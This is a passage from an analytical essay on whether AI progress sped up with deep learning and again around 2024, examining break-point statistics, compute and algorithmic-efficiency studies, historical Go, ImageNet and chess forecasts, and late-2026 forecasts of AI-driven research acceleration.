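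Seven fields are also too few for a powerful test. Three of them had switched to deep learning by the end of 2012, and there are 35 ways to choose three fields from seven. The strongest possible result, in which all three sped up more than any of the other four, would therefore have a 1 in 35 chance of occurring by luck, or about 3 percent. The chance of a result at least as strong as the second strongest would be nearly 6 percent.

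That calculation assumes that fields switched in random order, but they didn't. A field switches when a deep network beats its best older system, so the early fields were probably the ones where deep learning helped most. Chess, where the gain was small, switched last. Integer programming hasn't switched, and leaving it out would make deep learning look more effective.

The fields also influenced one another. AlphaGo Zero used shortcut connections between network layers, a technique taken from image recognition, and they account for part of Go's later progress. Researchers may have left older methods to work on neural networks, which would have slowed the fields used for comparison. Staggered adoption dates make a shared cause less likely, but they can't give an unbiased estimate of how much deep learning changed the slope.

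### Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

Researchers have far more results for recent language models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, using the method of Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI calculated it for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and 17 of them set a new record. It then tried 5,000 dates at which the trend might bend.

The best fit had a bend on 8 April 2024, when progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points per year, which Epoch AI describes as an acceleration of about 90 percent. A similar analysis found that growth in the time horizon calculated by METR, an AI evaluation group, accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time.

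The size and date of the acceleration are both uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals put the new rate at 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one and the date of the change between March 2023 and August 2024. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the doubling time for time horizons fell from seven months to four, which would be a 75 percent acceleration.

Epoch AI compared the bent line with a straight one using AIC and BIC, two scores that penalise extra coefficients, and both favoured the bend. But these penalties treat the break date as an ordinary coefficient, although Epoch AI had searched for it. Removing the AIC penalties leaves a test statistic of about 9.2. At the 5 percent level, the threshold is 3.8 for a date fixed in advance, but Andrews gives 9.1 for a search as wide as Epoch AI's, so the bend only just passes. With 17 records on a time trend, the correct threshold may well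 be higher.

Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples from the records, and the bent line had the better AIC in 90 percent of them. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one or two models. The resampling doesn't show how often a steady trend would produce such a bend by chance, because every sample comes from data that already contain the bend.

Ho and colleagues tested this with artificial data. A typical simulation covered 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years, with each model scored on a quarter of the benchmarks and the rate of progress doubling partway through. With moderate noise, their method detected the change within two or three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

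But in simulations of steady progress, the method still falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the period covered. At the average rate, even if the method never misses a real acceleration, a positive result should raise a prior estimate of 50 percent only to 72 percent, and one of 20 percent to 40 percent.

On the real data, the method found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just short of the doubling that Ho and colleagues required for a detection. Adding the sparse results from before 2023 reduced the ratio to about 1.7. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, not as proof.

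Epoch AI used a more demanding test in its April 2026 study. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, checked how well they predicted the results of later models, then added another result and repeated. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead. An extra coefficient helps a curve on this test only if it improves the predictions.

Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions for the capabilities index, the time horizon and a combined mathematics score. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, which may explain the difference. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break would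 be hard to detect.

### A jump, a bend or a change in the tests?

In its 2024 estimates of when the change happened, Epoch AI fitted two lines that had to meet at the break, so the slope could change there but the level could not jump. If the real change was a jump, the fit could only show it as something else, such as a change in slope.

Fitting two connected lines to a record that contains a jump can suggest a lasting change in slope that never happened. Suppose a record rises by 1 point a year from year 0 to year 9, with an extra jump of 2 points just before year 5. One best-fitting pair of connected lines has a slope of 1 until year 2 and 1.36 afterwards, which looks like a lasting acceleration that began about three years before the jump. Another pair, with a slope of 1.36 until year 7 and 1 afterwards, fits equally well but looks like a slowdown.

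Something similar could explain why the estimated bend comes in April 2024, even though OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until that September. The 2026 study avoids this problem by fitting separate lines, which allow both a jump and a new slope, like plotting deep networks and older systems separately in 2012. But researchers chose to separate reasoning models after seeing how well they performed, which is the problem Hansen described with the oil shock. Companies also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time, so the split can't identify which change mattered.

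There may not have been a break, since smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well as the separate lines. If progress followed such a curve, it was speeding up all along, and any date for the acceleration is an artefact of fitting straight lines. Epoch AI's earlier analysis didn't compare its bend with a smooth exponential.

The tests also changed, and many of the newer benchmarks cover mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, which suit reasoning models. If these benchmarks also separate good models from slightly better ones more sharply, steady progress could look faster on a combined scale. The method of Ho and colleagues corrects for this only if every benchmark's scores follow the S-shape it assumes. METR's time horizon could have a similar bias because it combines short tasks with longer, harder ones, so its agreement with the capabilities index is not fully independent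 evidence. Epoch AI also warns that the speedup may not extend to work that computers can't easily check.

Running models from 2022 and 2023 on the newer benchmarks would help separate real acceleration from changes in the tests, although the older models would score close to zero on the hardest benchmarks.

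## Does the change disappear when compute, data and effort are counted?

Faster growth in compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system, could explain much of the speedup after 2012. Around 2010, the compute used by leading systems began to grow nearly four times as fast as before. But nobody has shown that the speedup disappears once compute is counted. In translation and Go, older methods gained less from extra resources than deep learning did. Deep learning's success also gave researchers a reason to spend more on compute. The main studies that separate the effect of compute from that of better methods begin with AlexNet in 2012, so they don't cover the period before deep learning's rise.

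The hypothesis is easiest to state as a sum:

yearly progress = γ·g + a

Here g is the growth in inputs, in factors of ten a year, γ is the gain in performance from a tenfold increase in inputs, and a is the yearly gain from better methods when inputs stay the same. If γ is 1 and a is 0, progress triples when g rises from 0.2 to 0.6. A graph of performance over time then bends, but a graph of performance against the logarithm of inputs stays straight. If deep learning raised γ or a, the second graph bends too.

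### When did training compute speed up?

In 2018 OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It later added older systems, going back to 1959, and found that compute had doubled about every two years in that earlier period, roughly as fast as the number of transistors on a chip (Moore's law). Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 milestone systems and found a smaller change.

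| Study | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, break in 2012 | about 24 months | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, break in 2010 | 21.3 months | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, break in 2012 | 19.6 months | 5.7 months |

Sevilla and colleagues chose between 2010 and 2012 by judgement, since they saw no sudden change in the data around those years. They preferred 2010 because several deep networks were already competitive by then, speech researchers were taking them up, and training on graphics processors had become common, though OpenAI calls the use of these processors uncommon before 2012. The doubling times are nearly the same with either year. The earlier doubling time is estimated from only 19 systems over 58 years, but its error range of 17 to 29 months is still well above the later figures.

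OpenAI's estimate that training compute doubled every 3.4 months mostly reflects when its data ended. Companies began training much larger models in late 2015, and OpenAI's data stopped about two years later. For nearly the same period, Sevilla and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.7 months with all systems and 4.5 months without the largest ones.

Cheaper chips can't explain such fast growth in compute. OpenAI attributes it mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Most of the results it examined from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics processors, while large-scale results from the next two years used 10 to 100. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. The performance a dollar buys has doubled only every 1.7 years since 2023, and training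 costs are rising 3.5-fold a year.

### Performance against computing power

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared performance with computing power in five fields. The table's third column gives the share of the variation in performance that computing power explains. The last column gives the same share when the comparison uses changes from one observation to the next.

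| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share explained | Share explained, using changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 24% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error falls by 0.33°F | 94% | 37% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| BP's offshore oil exploration | success rate rises by 43 points | 85% | 18% |

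The last column compares changes because any two quantities that rise for decades will be strongly correlated, whether or not one causes the other. Most of the relationship in chess disappears in this comparison. Thompson and colleagues point out that the test is harsh, since programmers may need time to exploit new hardware. The relationship in protein folding remains, but the data cover only five systems.

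In chess, the simple correlation between computing power and ratings evidently overstates the effect of computing power, because software improved over the same decades. Each tenfold increase in computing power goes with a gain of 242 points. Computing power grew by 0.14 factors of ten a year, which would account for 34 of the 37.6 points that ratings gained annually. Yet Stockfish gained about 500 points in four years on identical processors. The study also measures chess computing power in positions examined per second, which rises when someone writes faster code and falls when a program such as AlphaZero spends longer on each position.

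The protein folding figures have a similar problem. When the Rosetta@home project gave one method ten times as much computation, its score on the hardest proteins rose by at most 3 points, less than half of the 6.7-point difference between systems in the table. The rest probably came from better methods.

Thompson and colleagues argue that more computing causes better results, citing experiments from the fields they study. Weather forecasters, for instance, can run a one-hour calculation for two hours and check whether the forecast improves. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers for this work, presumably because they expected results. This is good evidence that more computing helps, but it can't show how much of the historical gain came from it.

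A single line through the Go results doesn't rule out a break either. Programs typically fall about 400 Elo points away from the line, so the scatter could hide a sizable jump when a new method arrives.

### How much came from better algorithms?

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained well-known image networks and counted the operations each needed in training to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. EfficientNet made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations per pass. In translation, the transformer matched a 2014 network's performance three years later with 61 times less compute.

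The figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had reached nearly its full accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping it there would have reduced the gain to 30.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to published ImageNet results instead. They extended a data set from Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, which concludes that deep learning's progress in five areas relied strongly on computing power. Leaving out random error, the model is

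P = σ(C) · σ(D)

C = α₁ + α₂·(year − 2012) + α₃·ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β₂·(year − 2012) + β₃·ln(data)

P is the share of photographs that a network labels correctly on its first guess. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because the model multiplies the two terms, too little compute or data can hold accuracy down. Compute and data are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The coefficients α₂ and β₂ measure how much networks improve each year with the same resources, which Erdil and Besiroglu call algorithmic progress.

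The paper estimates α₂ at 0.159 and α₃ at 0.154, so a year of better algorithms raises C as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. This is equivalent to doubling compute every eight months. The average doubling time over resampled data is nine months, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 25 months.

The split of credit between algorithms and compute depends on which is counted first, because each adds less once the other has raised accuracy. Suppose a 2017 network uses ten times AlexNet's compute on the same number of photographs. With Erdil and Besiroglu's coefficients, predicted accuracy rises from 60.7 to 76.7 percent. The table shows how those 16 points divide under each order.

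| Order | Gain from algorithms | Gain from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 10.3 points | 5.8 points |
| Algorithms first | 12.5 points | 3.6 points |
| Average | 11.4 points | 4.7 points |

The average over all possible orders is called the Shapley value, and here algorithms get 71 percent of the credit. Adding data as a third input makes six orders to average. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 65 percent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a 2015 Microsoft network, to algorithms and 35 percent to compute. From AlexNet to ViT-e, a much larger and later network, the shares are 42 percent for algorithms, 44 percent for compute and 15 percent for data.

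Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of algorithmic progress because they had too few results to estimate a changing one, so their model can't be used to detect a speedup. The rate also depends on the target accuracy. In their model, the compute needed to reach 60 percent accuracy halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88 percent halves about every three weeks.

The yearly term also includes the effect of anything the model leaves out. The model includes the number of photographs, for example, but not how well someone chose them. For language models, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may explain most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared models and data sets from 2019 and later in small experiments and found that the newer data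 seemed to matter more than the newer models. But they call it naive to conclude that work on models was much less important.

### Does one line fit both sides of 2012?

Neither efficiency study can compare progress before and after deep learning took over image recognition, because both start with AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown say that AlexNet itself was probably a large gain in efficiency, since earlier systems would have needed far more compute to match it, but they don't estimate how much more. They suspect that new capabilities like AlexNet's account for more progress than the gains they measured.

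A rough calculation for ImageNet initially supports a single relationship between compute and error before and after 2012. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute for vision systems doubled every six months from 2009 to 2022, which is 0.6 factors of ten a year. After 2012, the contest's winning error halved 0.57 times a year, so each tenfold increase in compute accompanied about 0.95 halvings of the error. At the older pace of compute growth, the same relationship predicts 0.16 halvings a year, compared with an actual 0.13 in 2010–2011.

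The match is weaker than it looks because it relies on one interval between contests and on the compute of vision systems in general, rather than of the winners. OpenAI estimates that Microsoft's 2015 winner used about 22 times as much training compute as AlexNet, the 2012 winner. Its single-network error was about a quarter of AlexNet's, which is two halvings, or 1.5 for each tenfold increase in compute. That relationship predicts 0.26 halvings a year before 2012, twice the actual rate. Both calculations also attribute the gains from better algorithms to compute.

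More training data can't explain the change in the rate of progress on ImageNet, because the winners all used only the supplied photographs. It also can't explain IBM's progress in speech recognition between 2004 and 2017.

Data mattered in translation, but neural systems made better use of it. In Koehn and Knowles's experiments, doubling a large training collection helped the neural system more than the phrase-based one, so the neural system's performance rose more steeply with data. Go is a more extreme case, since faster processors had little effect on programs in the years before Monte Carlo tree search. In these two fields, counting inputs changes where the break appears but doesn't remove it.

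Effort is the hardest input to count. In their study of chess, Go and weather prediction, Thompson and colleagues treat labour as roughly constant, citing the US weather agency, whose staff fell from nearly 13,000 to 11,000 between 1997 and 2015. The agency's staffing is a poor guide to Go, where DeepMind's team was much larger than its rivals'. Hernandez and Brown report that private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, which suggests that many more people were working on these problems. They also cite economists who found that sustaining Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If image recognition is similar, some of its steady progress after 2012 came from a growing workforce. Nobody seems to have counted the researchers in each field well enough to say how much.

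### Spending followed success

Even with perfect records of compute, a comparison at equal compute could understate deep learning's effect, because part of that effect may have been to make more compute worth using. Similarly, if a new variety of wheat responds so well to fertiliser that farmers buy three times as much, a comparison at equal amounts of fertiliser would miss most of the variety's effect on the harvest.

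For both Go programs and very large models, a method that could use more computing came first, and the spending followed. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the cost of the hardware behind Go programs jumped twice, first in 2008, after Monte Carlo tree search had given programmers a way to use a supercomputer, and again with AlphaGo. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the very large models since 2015 to companies with bigger budgets than earlier researchers had.

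Compute still mattered. Deep networks would have improved much more slowly without the extra spending, and chips would have become faster and cheaper even without deep learning. Removing the effect of compute makes sense when measuring how good the algorithms were at a fixed budget, but an estimate of deep learning's effect on benchmark progress should include the part of the spending that deep learning caused.

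*On AI and Compute*, an early commentary on OpenAI's figures, agrees that people who learn how fast compute has grown should, by default, give algorithms less credit for recent progress. This makes sense if the extra compute would have helped older methods just as much, but less sense if the new algorithms made the compute worth buying.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The value of a new method can also depend on how much compute people have. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that many language researchers used earlier. They trained small versions of both, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and measured how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a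 harder one.

The advantage grows because the two networks improve at different rates. Suppose the reducible part of an LSTM's error falls in proportion to C⁻ᵖ as compute C increases, and a transformer's falls in proportion to C⁻ᑫ, where q is larger than p. The factor by which the transformer saves compute is then proportional to

C^(1 − p/q)

If p is three quarters of q, the saving grows with the fourth root of compute. Increasing compute 10,000-fold then makes the saving ten times as large, even though nobody has improved either network.

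Gundlach and colleagues extend their measured curves to estimate that the transformer had about a 77-fold advantage over LSTMs at the scale of leading models in 2017. They estimate that by 2023, switching from LSTMs to an early version of the transformer reduced the compute needed 352-fold. A better balance between the size of a network and the amount of text it learns from reduced it by another factor of 3.7. Most other improvements since 2017, such as new activation functions, each saved less than half the compute, and about the same proportion at every scale. Their estimated total for 2012 to 2023 is about 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and the better balance, whose savings depend on scale, account for 88 percent of that total in logarithmic terms.

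An earlier study led by Anson Ho estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the same years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that such estimates may be about ten times too high, because the most efficient algorithms also tended to get the most compute. The total from Gundlach and colleagues is also uncertain, because their experiments were tiny compared with the models of 2023, a small error in p or q would change the result a lot, and researchers have spent far more time learning to scale transformers than LSTMs.

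The apparent pace of algorithmic progress depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models are transformers that use only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year as compute increases, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold.

A new method's first benchmark result can therefore greatly understate its eventual effect. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method might do worse than its rivals at small scale and beat them only after someone spends much more on it. If so, the record shows a small jump at the takeover, or none, followed by faster progress as budgets grow. English–French translation looked much like this, with a tiny gain at the takeover and much larger ones afterwards. Speech researchers had also tried small neural networks two decades before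 the takeover, with little benefit.

The influence may also run the other way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* points out that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scale because budgets were growing. The usual model of algorithmic progress is C = A·T, where C is now an AI system's capability, A the quality of its algorithms and T its training compute. The paper offers C = min(A, T)·T as an extreme alternative. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 20 does nothing until compute grows too. If budgets had stayed flat after 2012, researchers might have found better algorithms for small computers instead, and no existing record can show how good those would have been.

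## Could trend extrapolation have predicted the change?

Extending the old trend would have worked well for chess and, with luck, for Go. On ImageNet it would have missed the 2017 error rate by a factor of almost seven. "Predicting the change" can mean three different things, though, and the records support them to different degrees:

- A forecaster could have named deep learning and said when it would take over.
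- The old trend already included past changes of method, so it would carry on through the next one.
- A forecaster who was honest about the uncertainty would have drawn error bands wide enough to include what happened.

Nothing in the records supports the claim that trend extrapolation could have identified deep learning as the method. A trend line contains only dates and scores, so it looks the same whatever method produced the scores. People who came close to naming deep learning used other evidence. Wegmann and Gillick, for example, relied on their experiments with artificial speech, but they didn't say what would replace the acoustic model or when.

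### Forecasts for Go

Go is the best test of the other two claims because several people gave forecasts before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016.

| Forecaster | When | Basis | Forecast for superhuman or champion-level Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | trend in program strength | about 2015 |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | 2014 | one dan a year | about 2024 |
| Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | 2014 | judgement | about 2024 |
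| Michael Bowling, game AI researcher | early 2015 | judgement | by 2020 at the latest |

Yamashita was about a year early. Extrapolating from the handicap games gives a similar answer. The best programs rose from 1 kyu to 3.5 dan between August 2008 and August 2011, and at that pace they would have reached 9 dan around the middle of 2016, a few months after AlphaGo did. But they were ahead of this trend in early 2012, then stalled for three years before jumping, so the same extrapolation would have badly overestimated their strength in 2015.

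In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also extrapolated a trend, but his date is nine years later than Yamashita's. Different assumed rates of progress explain little of that difference. By Wedd's rules, the best programs of 2014 were 3.5 stones below a top professional, a gap that would close in less than four years at one stone a year. Bostrom may have treated each professional grade as a full stone instead of a third of one. That would make the gap almost nine stones, which at the same rate would take close to the decade he predicted. Two people can therefore extend much the same trend and disagree by a factor of two or more about how far it has to go.

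Coulom knew as much about Go programs as anyone but was too pessimistic. Bowling's upper limit held, but "at most five years" is a much weaker prediction than a specific date. Around the same time, game AI experts at a gathering broadly agreed that Google or another large company could speed up progress with a concerted effort. Their forecast was good, and they reached it by considering resources rather than by extrapolating a trend.

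Expectations changed after DeepMind published the Fan Hui result. An expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *are humans dethroned in go ai experts weigh in* (2016) thought superhuman Go was quite likely within reach. On the eve of the Lee match, the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus both gave AlphaGo about a 65 percent chance. Yudkowsky later recalled that the best forecasters had put it nearer 20 percent, and that he had bet on their side. These forecasters were reacting to a program they had already read about, which is much easier than predicting it in 2014 would have been.

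### A model of forecast errors

To judge whether honest error bands would have covered the outcome, we need a rule for how wide they should be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one and tested it on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is the random deviation from that average in year t, with standard deviation K. Each deviation is permanent, so an unusually large drop in one year lowers the cost in every later year. The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes, then projects that trend τ years ahead from the latest value.

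The forecast can then go wrong in two ways. New surprises accumulate, which adds K²τ to the variance of the error. The estimated rate is also wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and the mistake grows with every year of the forecast, which adds K²τ²/m. Together:

error variance = K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The table shows the typical error, the square root of this variance, for records of different lengths.

| Yearly changes in the record (m) | 1 year ahead | 6 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
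|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4K | 6.5K | 10.5K |
| 5 | 1.1K | 3.6K | 5.5K |
| 28 | 1.0K | 2.7K | 3.7K |

Forecasters also have to estimate K from the same few changes. That multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 1.08 for 28 changes and 2 for five. They cannot estimate K from only one change.

Farmer and Lafond tested the rule by making forecasts from each past date, using only the previous five changes, and comparing them with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the model predicts, though somewhat faster, because a year of fast progress tends to be followed by another. Some of the technologies had clear breaks in their trends. The measured errors include these breaks, which were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

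This is the best general evidence that trends continue through changes of method, but it has limits as a guide to benchmarks. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, used whatever data were available and dropped 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster working when those records began couldn't have known which technologies to drop.

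Knowing the inputs might not have helped much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### ImageNet and chess

In 2011, a forecaster had one yearly change in ImageNet's winning error to extrapolate from, a drop of 0.13 halvings. At that rate, the error would have reached 15 percent by 2017, but the actual winner's error was 2.3 percent.

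To calculate the error band, the forecaster would have had to borrow a value for K from research on other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily. Their fitted line gives a K of about 0.13 halvings for a technology improving at ImageNet's early pace. The 95 percent band for 2012 then runs from 18.5 to 30 percent error, and AlexNet's 16.4 percent falls below it. For 2017 the band runs from 5 to 46 percent, and the actual result is even further below it.

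Image recognition may have been more erratic than most technologies. Its yearly gains after 2011 had a standard deviation of 0.25 halvings. With that K, the 2017 band runs from 1.7 percent to more than 100 percent. That range includes the actual outcome, but also almost any other, including image recognition getting much worse. With so short a record, a band wide enough to be safe would have been too wide to use for planning.

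The forecast recovered quickly, however. In 2014 the average gain since 2010 was 0.52 halvings a year. Extending that average for three years gives an error rate of 2.3 percent in 2017, which was the actual figure. The match is partly luck, since a very fast year in 2015 made up for a slow one in 2016, and the 95 percent band still runs from about 0.5 to 10 percent. But a forecaster could have made this prediction by updating the trend line, without knowing anything about convolutional networks.

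Chess had a far longer record, with 28 yearly changes in the Swedish ratings from 1984 to 2012. That trend predicts a top rating of 3675 in 2020, when a program with a neural network first led the list. The actual top rating was 3573. It was about 100 points below the trend, or less than two years of progress, whereas a deep learning breakthrough would have put it above.

If the 2008 jump counts as ordinary variation, the yearly scatter in the chess ratings is at least 38 points. The 95 percent band for 2020 then extends about 240 points above and below the forecast, and the actual rating is well inside it. Even after the nearly flat ratings of 2020–2023, the 2023 leader is just within the band for that year. Both ratings therefore fall within the range a forecaster could have given without knowing about neural networks.

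In speech recognition, the answer depends on when someone checks the forecast. The line through Cambridge's early scores predicts the 2017 error rate almost exactly, but for August 2011 it predicts 8 percent, half the best published error rate on that test. Anyone who checked in 2011 would have decided that the trend had broken and might well have abandoned the forecast.

### Can someone always find a smooth curve?

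These mixed results have contributed to a long argument about whether AI progress is continuous. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, expects important measures to change smoothly once many people are working on them. He argues that before anyone builds a system that is very good at a valuable task, someone will usually have built a slightly worse one, because that would already be worth money. A sudden gain requires everyone to have missed an opportunity, which is less likely when many people are looking.

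On this view, jumps should be largest in neglected fields, and the improvements when deep learning took over each field fit that reasonably well. Speech recognition and translation already had large commercial and government efforts, and the first deep learning records there were tiny improvements. The visible jumps came in ImageNet, which had four competing teams in 2011, and Go, where most programs were written by one or two people. This is a comparison of only four fields, and it doesn't cover the rate of progress after the takeover. Speech recognition improved much faster afterwards, despite having no jump at the start.

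Yudkowsky replies that someone can always find a smooth curve after the event. One reader of the debate gave an extreme example: progress in computer Go looks continuous if you plot only Elo ratings, only inside DeepMind, and for only four of the 54 years that people have worked on it. Everyone outside DeepMind saw only a program that beat a professional without warning, and they couldn't have forecast the win from a curve they hadn't seen.

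Go supports this objection. In the years-of-progress calculations, AlphaGo is on trend if the count starts in March 2012 and about three years ahead if it starts in March 2015. Nobody had chosen either start date beforehand. Yamashita and Bostrom did make forecasts in advance, but their predicted dates were nine years apart.

Yudkowsky also stresses that a simple improvement can greatly increase an AI's capability. Within about two years, Go went from programs that no professional feared to one that no human could match, and AlphaGo Zero had a simpler design than its predecessors. This didn't require any program to improve its own code. The evidence gives less support to his claim that AI should pass through the human range quickly. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) finds that chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner level to beyond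 the best humans, and Go programs also took decades.

Hanson thinks the dispute is about how much a few architectural insights matter compared with a mass of detailed content. If most of a system's ability comes from many small pieces, its progress will be steady, and no team will get far ahead of others that are putting together the same pieces. For example, the program that beat the human champions in 2015 at Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers, had gained about 400 Elo points in a year. Two or so of its improvements added 80 points each, a few more added 25 to 35 each, and many others were tiny.

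Stockfish's gains before 2020 also fit Hanson's account. AlphaGo Zero fits Yudkowsky's account, since much of its gain came from two changes to the network. The large reduction in compute from the switch to transformers fits Yudkowsky's account too. Both kinds of progress evidently happen, and the records before a new method takes over don't show which kind is coming.

Grace took up the question in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), and her group has approached it through base rates. In its study of 38 technologies, big jumps in overall performance were rare. This suggests extending the trend by default while leaving some probability for a jump. I find this more useful than either side's general principle, because it produces a number that we can correct in light of later events. However, it is little help in predicting slopes, and the slope caused most of the forecast's error on ImageNet.

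In late 2021 and early 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky did put numbers on one question, whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Both thought it unlikely, with Christiano at 8 percent and Yudkowsky at 16 percent or more. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard. The result is evidence for Yudkowsky's view by a factor of about two, enough to move someone from 50 percent confidence in it to 67 percent.

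### Two S-curves

Forecasters today face the same choice with language models. METR's time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and a straight line through their logarithms explained 98 percent of the variation. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that a plateau fits the same data about as well.

They start with a single S-curve through the 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up in absolute terms, came out at 6 June 2025. They then build a model with two parts:

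h(t) = γ₁·b(t)·(1 + γ₂·r(t))

The time horizon depends on the ability of the underlying language model and on the extra ability it gains from being trained to reason, which is zero for models without reasoning. Both abilities follow S-curves. Because the two multiply, overall growth can keep looking exponential if a new S-curve takes off as the old one flattens. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of any number of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially before the first inflection point, grows more slowly between the first and the last, and levels off after that.

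They date the inflection in basic ability to November 2024 and the one in reasoning to June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

Anyone who extends METR's trend line through changes of method is predicting that advances as useful as reasoning will keep appearing. Ge and colleagues agree that breakthroughs have been common for a decade but point out that nothing guarantees the next one. Improvements kept coming on ImageNet from 2014 to 2017, but not in speech recognition on English phone calls from 2004 to 2011.

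The statistical case for the plateau is weaker than the argument for it. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted the single curve to minimise squared error in raw time, while METR fitted its line to the logarithm of time. Squared error in raw time depends almost entirely on the last few models, which have the longest horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they calculated every error on the data used for fitting. Whether an exponential or a plateau fits better depends partly on the scale used.

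Later evidence doesn't favour the single S-curve. On such a curve, the percentage growth rate falls continuously, reaching half its starting value at the inflection point. If the inflection came in June 2025, doubling times should have lengthened since then, but one company's record shows them getting shorter.

### The forecasts of late 2026

In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which combines its models' scores on many tests into an internal index. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that the index had risen about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with 15 before, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95 percent interval for that ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the tests' difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for about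 80 percent of the speedup by October 2026.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecast dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would choose to keep over a team of the world's best human researchers. The table lists several of their methods.

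| What they extrapolate | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| how much staff say AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| the research speedup from each extra point of general capability | July or December 2027 |
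| their full model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

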